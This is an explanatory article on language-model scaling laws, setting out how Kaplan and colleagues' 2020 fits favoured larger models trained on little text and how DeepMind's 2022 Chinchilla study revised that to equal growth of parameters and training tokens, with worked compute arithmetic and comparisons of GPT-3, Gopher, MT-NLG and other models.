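# The Chinchilla revision of 2022 and the unused training text it exposed

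## What is compute-optimal training, and what does data headroom mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its quality depends heavily on the size of the network, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Between 2020 and early 2022, laboratories spent most of their growing budgets on making models larger. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Within two years, Microsoft and NVIDIA had trained a model three times as large on slightly less text.

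In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that existing large models were too big and had been trained on too little text for the computation they used. They supported this with a model called Chinchilla. It was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same computation, and it did better on nearly every test. If the extra text explains the improvement, the developers of earlier models had left useful text unused. The amount depends on which text is counted.

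### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Before training, a program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The ratio of words to tokens varies. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens from 16.2 billion words of web text, or 0.7 words per token, while *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses about 0.8. A reasonable average for English is 0.75.

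The rate also varies with the vocabulary. AI21 Labs gave its Jurassic-1 model a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, many of them whole phrases, compared with GPT-3's 50,000. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) report in *Jurassic-1* that the model needs 28 percent fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same text. Its 300 billion training tokens therefore hold about as much text as 420 billion of GPT-3's. Comparisons of token counts between models are only approximate for this reason.

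A model's parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the model's size is the number of parameters (N). During training, the model predicts each token from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens and expressed in units called nats. Lower is better. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) reported the loss of Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) on held-out text. It was 3.15 after the first billion training tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 after 270 billion. This means the model typically gave the right token a chance of about 1 in 23, then 1 in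 10, then 1 in 6. The loss fell more between 1 billion and 12 billion tokens than over the remaining 258 billion.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, provided that the model has enough training text. In practice, a laboratory can train many small models cheaply, fit the curve and extrapolate from it to choose the dimensions of a large model that it can afford to train only once.

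Training tokens (D) are all the tokens that a model processes in training, repeats included. One pass through a dataset is an epoch. Developers sample good sources more heavily than poor ones, so a single run can go through one source several times and never finish another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through only 44 percent of its filtered web pages. By the paper's figures, about 240 billion of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were distinct text. Experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that repeated text helps a model less than new text, but that the difference in loss is negligible over a few epochs.

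### What training costs

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, or FLOPs. A simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the work that each parameter does on each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes a backward pass through the network, at about twice the cost of the forward one, so four more. For GPT-3 the rule gives

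6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Researchers often quote training compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days, so that machine would have needed about ten years.

The rule omits some of the computation, chiefly part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put the omitted part at usually less than 10 percent of the total for the models they examined. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule differed from a fuller count by at most 10 percent for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The gap is wider for Gopher. The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, compared with 5.76 × 10²³ in DeepMind's original count and 6.3 × 10²³ in Hoffmann and colleagues' revised one. These differences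 matter little when the disputed quantities differ by factors of four or more. The rule also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, which is true of the models discussed here but not of designs that use only part of the network at a time.

### Why a fixed budget forces a choice

A laboratory usually knows its compute budget before training starts, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Once C is fixed, N and D are inversely proportional. With GPT-3's budget, OpenAI could have trained a model half the size on 600 billion tokens, one a tenth of the size on 3 trillion, or one with 1.75 trillion parameters on 30 billion.

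Both extremes waste the money. A very small model cannot capture much of the structure of language however much text passes through it, and a very large one that has processed little text has had no chance to put its capacity to use. Somewhere between them lies the split with the lowest loss. That split is compute-optimal, and the question that divides the two studies is how to find it:

minimise L(N, D) subject to 6ND = C.

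In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, so ten times the compute would mean about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this in March 2022, finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase.

Hoffmann and colleagues called the large models of their day "undertrained", meaning that a smaller model, trained on more text with the same compute, would have reached a lower loss. The developers of those models did stop training while the loss was still falling, but so does anyone who trains compute-optimally. Both groups agreed that running a large model until it stops improving is a poor use of compute.

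The definition also covers only the compute used for training. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, which is another reason to prefer one, but that saving doesn't affect the compute-optimal split.

### The large models of 2020 to 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with five of the largest models of the time. The most important number for the argument is the ratio of training tokens to parameters.

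| Model | Developer | Paper | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| LaMDA | Google | 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion (disputed) | 1.2 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
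| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, the number of parameters tripled while the amount of training text stayed about the same, so the ratio of text to parameters fell. Some of this was imitation. Lieber and colleagues adopted training settings from the GPT-3 paper and partly tried to replicate the structure of its training data.

The LaMDA row's figure of 168 billion tokens is doubtful, and its source is unclear. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the model, reports training compute of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOPs. Dividing that by six times the number of parameters gives about 430 billion tokens. The same paper lists 3 million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or about 770 billion tokens. The true ratio of tokens to parameters could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6, and even 5.6 is far below Chinchilla's 20.

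### Two measures of headroom

Data headroom is the usable text that a training run left out but that could have improved the model. Estimates of its size vary widely, often because people hold different things constant when they calculate it.

Fixed-compute headroom is the extra text that the laboratory could have used with the compute it actually spent, by training a smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the optimum for Gopher's compute budget was about 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its fixed-compute headroom was about 1.2 trillion. This figure is somewhat uncertain because their methods put the best size anywhere from 40 to 70 billion parameters, which corresponds to 2.4 trillion down to 1.4 trillion tokens at that budget.

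Fixed-size headroom keeps the model size constant and lets the compute budget grow. For a model of GPT-3's size, Hoffmann and colleagues' table of optimal runs gives 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, each over twelve times what GPT-3 used. (The paper's running text gives 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.) OpenAI could not have trained a 175-billion-parameter model on that much text with the compute it used, which was enough for only 300 billion tokens.

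Suppose the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, and a model's ratio is too low by a factor of k. For GPT-3, which had 1.7 tokens per parameter, k is nearly 12. Correcting the ratio at the same model size multiplies both the text and the compute by k. Correcting it with the same compute means dividing the parameters by the square root of k and multiplying the tokens by the same amount. For GPT-3, that square root is about 3.4, which gives a model with 51 billion parameters and about 1 trillion tokens. So "GPT-3 should have had 3.7 trillion tokens" and "GPT-3's budget could have used 1 trillion" are both fair readings of the 2022 result, but only the second is a criticism of how OpenAI used its compute.

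### Text used, prepared corpus and text stock

Headroom also presupposes that text was available, which can mean several things. The text used in a run is what the model processed. A prepared corpus is text that a laboratory has collected, filtered and deduplicated. The text stock is all the text that someone could in principle collect.

DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, which *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives as 12.8 percent of the company's prepared corpus. The full corpus held about 2.35 trillion tokens, enough for the 1.5 trillion of the compute-optimal run. For MT-NLG, Smith and colleagues had prepared 339 billion tokens and used 270 billion. By the same algebra, their compute budget would have suited a model of about 85 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, five times what they had prepared, so they would have had to collect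 the rest.

The stock of text was larger by orders of magnitude. In a later version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that web pages indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. An estimate that large shows that text existed, but it is little evidence that a laboratory could have had it ready in time. It is no evidence that a model would have gained from it, since much of the web is duplicated or worthless for training.

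Preparing web text for training takes work and discards most of the text. Smith and colleagues started from two snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Only about a quarter of the documents were in English and contained body text. A quality filter removed around 80 percent of the remaining text, and the team then removed near-duplicates, both within the snapshots and against its other sources. This left 151 billion tokens from the two snapshots.

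## Why did the 2020 scaling laws call for so little text?

Before 2020, developers typically trained a language model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, calculated that developers could reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping well before the loss levels off. To find how fast model size should grow relative to the amount of text, the team trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI then relied on the result for a model more than a hundred times larger.

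### The experiments behind the laws

The models were Transformers, the network design used by GPT-3 and its successors, and they ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent each vocabulary entry and each position in a passage, because the trends were cleaner without them. Excluding embeddings lowers the count by less than 1 percent for a model of GPT-3's size, but by more than half for the smallest models.

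The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma" (roughly, net upvotes). It held about 23 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also trained on subsets of it, down to 22 million tokens, to see what happens when text runs short.

Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. Each step updated the parameters once, using a batch of about 524,000 tokens of text, so a full run processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through WebText2. At the largest model size, this would take about 14 PF-days of compute. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero by the end. The team estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through long ones, a shortcut that Hoffmann and colleagues later blamed for part of the disagreement.

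From these runs came a power law for each input, valid when nothing else holds the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the text lowers the loss by 6 percent, compared with 5 percent for doubling the parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that these figures seem to contradict the advice to use compute mostly for adding parameters.

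"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured L(D), the test loss as a function of dataset size, by training a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of different sizes, repeating each subset until the test loss stopped improving. The experiment limited text but not compute. The exponent of 0.095 therefore measures how much additional distinct text helps a model that can train on it as many times as is useful. A laboratory with plenty of text and a fixed compute budget has a different problem, for which the paper gives a separate rule.

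### How much text prevents overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. A large model with little text will do this if training goes on long enough. Kaplan and colleagues combined their two laws into one formula for the loss a model reaches when training stops at the best moment:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

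Here D is the amount of distinct text, N_c and D_c are constants that depend on the vocabulary, and the fitted exponents were α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. With unlimited text, D_c / D falls to zero and the formula depends on N alone. The penalty for limited text depends on the ratio of N^0.74 to D, where 0.74 is α_N / α_D. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the text to keep the penalty constant.

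Repeated runs of the same model differed in loss by about 0.02, so the team took that as the largest penalty worth ignoring. This gives a minimum:

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

By this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2, and a model with 175 billion parameters needs about 1 trillion. That is over three times what GPT-3 processed, but the rule applies to models trained until they stop improving, and GPT-3's training ended long before that point. Kaplan and colleagues warned that training until a model stops improving is not usually the most efficient use of compute.

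### Deriving the compute-optimal split

For a fixed budget the paper uses a different formula, which describes how the loss falls in the course of training when the model never runs out of new text:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

In this fit, N_c is 6.5 × 10¹³ and S_c is 2,100. The N term, where N is the number of parameters, is the loss the model would approach if training never ended. The S term is the extra loss from stopping after S steps. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the N term is 2.28. The S term is 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000.

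Steps need care, because a step on a large batch does more good than a step on a small one. Small batches give noisy updates, and adding text to the batch averages the noise away, so the run needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain point the noise is mostly gone and additional text per step achieves little. This point is the critical batch size. Kaplan and colleagues found that it depends on the current loss and hardly at all on the size of the model:

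B = 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens

The critical batch size is about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and about 7.4 million at a loss of 2. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute. In the formulas, S is the minimum number of steps, and C_min is the paper's symbol for the minimum compute. If a laboratory trains at the critical batch size and uses C compute, its C_min is C/2.

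The split then follows in a few lines. Compute is six times parameters times tokens, and the tokens are the batch size times the number of steps, so C_min = 6NBS and S = C_min / (6NB). Substituting this into the learning curve gives

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (6NB × S_c / C_min)^0.76.

Now only N is free. Raising N shrinks the size term, but it enlarges the training term, because a bigger model gets fewer steps from the same budget. The lowest loss is where a small change in N makes the two effects cancel. (B depends on the loss, but at the minimum the loss isn't changing, so B can be treated as a constant.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

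0.077 × size term = 0.76 × training term.

At the optimum, the training term is about 10 percent of the size term, whatever the budget. A compute-optimal run therefore stops when its loss is about 10 percent above what the same model would eventually reach. By the paper's estimate, researchers at the time usually kept training until the loss was within about 2 percent of that level.

Because the ratio between the terms is fixed, both must fall at the same rate as the total loss. The size term falls with the 0.077th power of N, so cutting the loss by 5 percent requires almost twice the parameters. The training term falls with the 0.76th power of S, so the same cut requires only 7 percent more steps. The critical batch size rises by 28 percent. Dividing each of the three contributions by their sum gives each quantity's share of the growth in compute.

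| Quantity | Growth for 5 percent lower loss | Exponent from the formula | Exponent measured directly | Growth for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 1.95 times | 0.68 | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| Batch size (B) | 1.28 times | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| Steps (S) | 1.07 times | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.1 times |
| Training tokens (B × S) | 1.37 times | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.9 times |

The final column uses the better-known measured exponents, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Kaplan and colleagues obtained them by finding the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitting a line through the results. From the formula, they calculate an exponent of 0.71 for N because they rounded an intermediate figure to 0.054. Their appendix gives that figure as 0.052, which leads to 0.68. The DeepMind paper lists growth factors of 5.5 and 1.8 instead of 5.4 and 1.9 because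 of slightly different rounding.

The law called for little text because the training term appeared to fall steeply. A few more steps were enough to keep it at 10 percent, so almost all the remaining compute could go toward a larger model to reduce the size term, which falls slowly. Most of the additional tokens came from larger batches. The number of steps hardly grew, and the team thought its true exponent might be zero.

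The correction for batch size made the advice less extreme. Before it, the measured exponent for the parameter count N was 0.88. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) closely reproduced this figure by matching the batch size and learning-rate schedule of the original runs. With that exponent, ten times the compute brings 7.6 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens. At GPT-3's compute budget, the uncorrected fit gives a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on only 24 billion tokens.

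### What the law gave at GPT-3's budget

An exponent describes growth. To get an actual model size one also needs the constants, and an appendix to the paper lists them:

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C_min^0.73

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C_min^0.27

C_min is measured in PF-days. GPT-3's training used 3,640 PF-days, which corresponds to a C_min of about 1,820 if training ran at the critical batch size. For that value, the formulas give 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens.

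The main text of the paper has a different formula for the tokens, 4 × 10¹⁰ × C_min^0.26, which gives 280 billion. Training a model of the recommended size, 310 billion parameters, on that many tokens would take about 6,100 PF-days under the rule C = 6ND, far more than the budget of 3,640. Training it on 150 billion tokens would take about 3,300 PF-days, and 170 billion would use up the budget almost exactly. The appendix is therefore more reliable than the main text on this point.

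A separate group's fit supports this reading. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) fitted their own scaling law to English-language runs while planning BLOOM, a multilingual model for the open research collaboration BigScience. For a budget of 4,500 PF-days, their law gave 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. The 2020 constants give about 360 billion and 180 billion for the same budget.

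GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, a little over half the number the law called for, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, nearly twice the law's figure. By the law's own terms, this departure required little extra compute. Loss changes so little near the optimal model size that, according to Kaplan and colleagues, any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. For a model the size of GPT-3, their formula gives 22 percent.

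The same flatness makes the recommended size hard to estimate precisely. Using the constants from the learning-curve formula instead of the direct fit moves the optimum for GPT-3's budget to about 100 billion parameters and 520 billion tokens, but the predicted loss is nearly identical, 1.81 compared with 1.83. An error of a few percent in the measured loss can therefore change the recommended size by a factor of two or three.

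OpenAI credited the scaling laws for its approach to GPT-3, writing that "we train much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Its example was RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million parameters. A version of GPT-3 almost ten times as large took about the same compute, roughly 50 petaflop/s-days. With that much compute, RoBERTa-Large must have processed about 2 trillion tokens. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) lists the sizes of RoBERTa's five sources, which total roughly 40 billion tokens, so the model went over them about 50 times. GPT-3 used several times as much distinct text, so "fewer tokens" in OpenAI's sentence meant fewer passes over the text.

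The law was also much closer to Chinchilla's ratio at the scale where the team had measured it. At a C_min of 1 PF-day, it gives 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, or about 15 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 gives nearly the same result, 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens. But because N grows much faster than D under the law, tokens per parameter fall as C^-0.46. At GPT-3's budget, which is 1,820 times larger, the law's ratio is about 0.5. Most of the difference between the two studies at that budget comes from extrapolating an exponent across more than three orders of magnitude of compute.

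Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical explanation for any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They acknowledged having little confidence in their predictions of the critical batch size outside the range of losses they had measured. They also acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early, the kind of run they recommended based on the law.

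### Why later models stayed near 300 billion tokens

Under the 2020 law, the amount of text should increase slowly rather than stay constant. For four later budgets, the table compares the values given by the 2020 constants with what the developers built or planned. The token counts for the 2020 constants are calculated from C = 6ND.

| Model | Compute (PF-days) | Parameters by the law | Tokens by the law | Actual parameters | Actual tokens |
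|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 310 billion | 170 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| BLOOM (planned) | 4,500 | 360 billion | 180 billion | 176 billion | 300 to 400 billion |
| Gopher | 5,830 | 440 billion | 190 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| MT-NLG | 9,940 | 650 billion | 220 billion | 530 billion | 270 billion |

All four models have more text and fewer parameters than the law calls for, so a laboratory that followed it exactly would have used even less text. However, MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3 and 10 percent less text, whereas the law calls for about 30 percent more text for that increase in compute.

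OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave each 300 billion tokens instead of applying the scaling law to each model. The smallest got 2,400 tokens per parameter. Using the same number of tokens for all sizes makes it easy to see the effect of size alone, but that number can't be optimal for more than one of them.

Other laboratories then reused GPT-3's total of 300 billion tokens. Artetxe and colleagues, at Meta, did so "following" the GPT-3 paper, and explained in a footnote that they were keeping the total the same. This made sense because they were comparing their models with OpenAI's published results. Their corpus held only 112 billion tokens, so they repeated text to reach the total.

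For Jurassic-1 the evidence is less direct. Lieber and colleagues took settings from OpenAI that included the batch size of 3.2 million tokens and the peak learning rate. They don't say that they also copied the figure of 300 billion training tokens, but copying is the natural explanation when so many other settings match.

Rae and colleagues trained all six Gopher models, including the smallest at 44 million parameters, for 300 billion tokens, but gave no reason for the figure. A shortage of text can't have been the reason, since they had prepared nearly eight times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many recent large models had trained for about 300 billion tokens because their developers followed the 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3's training setup. They were judging most of those models from outside, but their explanation is close to a first-hand account for Gopher, because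 Jack Rae and Sebastian Borgeaud, the first two names on the Gopher paper, also co-wrote the Chinchilla paper.

Before collecting the data for MT-NLG, Smith and colleagues set a target of around 150 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and they chose how strictly to filter the pages partly to reach their overall token goal. They don't explain how they chose that goal. They say they were drawn to the project by the improvement others had seen from making models larger, and they estimated their learning rate by extending the trend in GPT-3's settings. GPT-3 likely influenced their token goal too, but they don't say so.

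BLOOM is the only model in the table whose developers fully explained the choice. Le Scao and colleagues used their fit to set two limits for their compute budget, a maximum of 392 billion parameters and a minimum of 165 billion training tokens. They then chose 300 to 400 billion tokens, at the upper end of what others had used for models of that size, so that languages with little text would still get enough. With that many tokens, the budget allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters, and they settled on 176 billion.

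Some large models of the period don't fit the pattern. Le Scao and colleagues also list two Chinese models trained on less text than any model in the table: PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, and Yuan, with 245 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. LaMDA may have been trained on far more than 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) adds another figure to the conflicting ones already mentioned for that model: 674 billion tokens, four times the number in the Chinchilla paper.

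### A contradiction between the laws

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. According to the compute law, the loss under a well-divided budget falls as C_min^−0.050, so ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. But the larger budget uses only 1.9 times the text, and L(D) gives the lowest loss any model can reach with a given amount of text. With 1.9 times the text, that minimum falls by only about 6 percent. The predicted loss starts well above the minimum but falls faster, so it must eventually cross it. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than L(D) allows.

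They arrived at the same problem from the overfitting rule. If D must grow as N^0.74, and N grows as C^0.73, then text must grow as C^0.54 to keep overfitting under control. Compute-optimal training supplies text that grows only as C^0.27. At some point a model would begin to overfit even though it never processed the same text twice. (The figure of 0.54 is close to the exponent that DeepMind later found for text, but it was not a proposal for dividing a budget. Parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.54 would together need more compute than there is.)

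The paper puts the point where the curves cross at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It describes these values as highly uncertain, by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The crossing point moves substantially depending on which of the paper's formulas for tokens is used. The appendix's formula gives about 11,000 PF-days and 250 billion tokens, while the main text's formula gives about 106,000 PF-days and 810 billion tokens. The published compute value matches the first calculation, but the published token count is closer to the second.

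*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* accepted the obvious reading, that the laws fail at or before the point where they cross. It also conjectured that a model at that point may have learned everything that can reliably be learned from text, which would make 1.7 nats an estimate of how unpredictable language itself is. The slow growth in text would then never be a problem, because models would have nothing more to learn from it by the time it ran short. The alternative was that the growth rate for text was too low. The paper acknowledged that this rate couldn't continue forever, but did not present it as a fault in training runs of the size then possible.

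In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the crossing, the point at which its laws were expected to break down, as many orders of magnitude away. Within months, GPT-3 had used 3,640 PF-days of compute, which was already inside the estimate's range of uncertainty. MT-NLG later used 9,940, almost exactly the published value. A strict comparison uses C_min, the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, which halves both numbers, but even then MT-NLG was within a factor of about two. Laboratories were using the 2020 laws to help plan models that were reaching the crossing.

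Developers have since trained models on well over 10¹² tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as trained on 36 trillion.

### The same rule for images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, much of the same OpenAI team tested whether the rule applied only to language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The same method works because all of these can be turned into sequences of tokens. An image, for example, becomes a list of colour values, and the model predicts each value from the ones before it.

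The best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate for every type of data. The exponent was 0.71 for video, 0.69 for mathematics and between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, depending on their resolution and encoding. If model size (N) grows as roughly C^0.7, where C is compute, the number of training tokens grows as C^0.3, or N^0.4, so doubling the model would call for only about a third more data. The researchers had not expected the exponents to be so similar, and they concluded that larger budgets should go mostly into larger models for all these types of data.

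This agreement probably made the 2020 rule more convincing, but it was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Henighan and colleagues took the exponent for language from the January paper instead of measuring it again. For the other kinds of data, they used the same basic approach as that paper, comparing the learning curves of models of different sizes and picking the best at each level of compute. If that approach favoured large models, it could do so for images as well as for text, and agreement between the fields would not reveal it.

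They also found the contradiction with small images, where, as with text, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the amount of data permits. They pointed out that such a crossing is inevitable, because power laws are straight lines on a logarithmic plot and two lines with different slopes must meet. But changing the exponent for model size by 5 percent moved the projected crossing a great deal.

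This time they suggested a resolution that affected how much text models would need. Larger models learn more from each token, and their learning curves approach L(D), the best loss that a given amount of data allows. They proposed that the curves would eventually merge with L(D). A model would then learn as much from a single pass through the data as from repeated passes, and the loss could fall no faster than new data allowed. If so, they wrote, the "relative scaling of optimal model and dataset sizes may eventually change", and the trends for overfitting might ultimately determine the balance between the two.

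Henighan and colleagues left the hypothesis for future work and did not calculate a new split. The overfitting rule from January suggests roughly how large the change might have been. If D grows as N^0.74 and the product of N and D grows in proportion to compute, ten times the compute goes into 3.8 times the parameters and 2.7 times the tokens. That is much nearer to equal growth than 5.4 and 1.9. But they expected the change only near the crossing, and until then they still advised putting most of the compute into larger models.

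## How did Chinchilla show that models needed more text?

Kaplan and colleagues had varied the size of their models but had given nearly all of them the same training schedule. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues varied both the size and the planned length of training. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. From these runs they estimated in three ways how best to split compute between parameters and tokens, and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They then trained one large model, Chinchilla, using roughly the split they recommended, and compared it with Gopher.

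DeepMind's test models were also larger than OpenAI's. An appendix lists 50 model designs, 34 of them with more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. DeepMind's largest test model was a little under a quarter of Chinchilla's size, so DeepMind extrapolated much less far to its final model than OpenAI did to GPT-3. The listed sizes include the embeddings and are slightly ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard formula gives sizes up to 15.2 percent different, but that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter with either set of sizes.

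### The best run at each level of compute

For the training-curve method, the team used models from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times and planned for the longest run to use 16 times as much text as the shortest. Over the planned length of each run, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak.

The loss in each run traces a curve that falls as the run uses more compute. A small model improves quickly and then slows down. A large one starts slowly, because each token costs more compute, and overtakes the small one later. When all the curves are on one plot, their lower edge shows the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues read off this edge at 1,500 levels, noting each time which model was lowest and how many tokens it had processed. Power laws fitted to these points gave

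N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

When compute quadruples, the optimal number of parameters and the optimal number of training tokens therefore each double. At Gopher's budget, which the team took to be 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the fit gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

Every point on the lower edge of the loss curves came from the last 15 percent of a run. A model partway through a long run did worse than one near the end of a shorter run, so the team concluded that the learning-rate schedule should match the planned amount of text.

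### Loss valleys at fixed compute

The fixed-compute method is closer to the choice a laboratory faces. The team set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on as much text as the budget allowed, and recorded only the final loss. The largest budget is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, but a 16-billion-parameter model on only about 31 billion.

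The final losses for one compute budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. Loss rises at one end because the models are too small, and at the other because they have had too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted power laws to the nine results. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. For Gopher's budget, the power laws give 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

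A parabola only approximates the shape of the valley. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for a loss formula like Chinchilla's, using a parabola underestimates the best number of tokens by up to about 5 percent, and that the error can be larger if the sampled sizes aren't centred on the minimum.

Extrapolation is a bigger source of uncertainty, since Gopher's compute budget was 192 times the largest of the nine. The interval for the parameter exponent runs from 0.462 to 0.534. Over a 192-fold increase in compute, that range changes the recommended model size by a substantial factor of about 1.5, but the difference between 0.49 and the 2020 law's 0.73 changes it by a factor of 3.5.

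The team repeated this method on two other collections of text, using four compute budgets for each. On C4, a cleaned set of web pages, the exponents for parameters and tokens were both 0.50. On GitHub code, they were 0.53 and 0.47. Code is very different from prose, so the near-equal growth probably doesn't depend much on the kind of text. But there is less evidence than for the main dataset, and the paper gives no intervals for these exponents.

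### A formula for the loss

The third estimate comes from fitting one equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in many ways. The size term, A / N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however good the training. The text term, B / D^β, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens, before the model is as good as its size allows.

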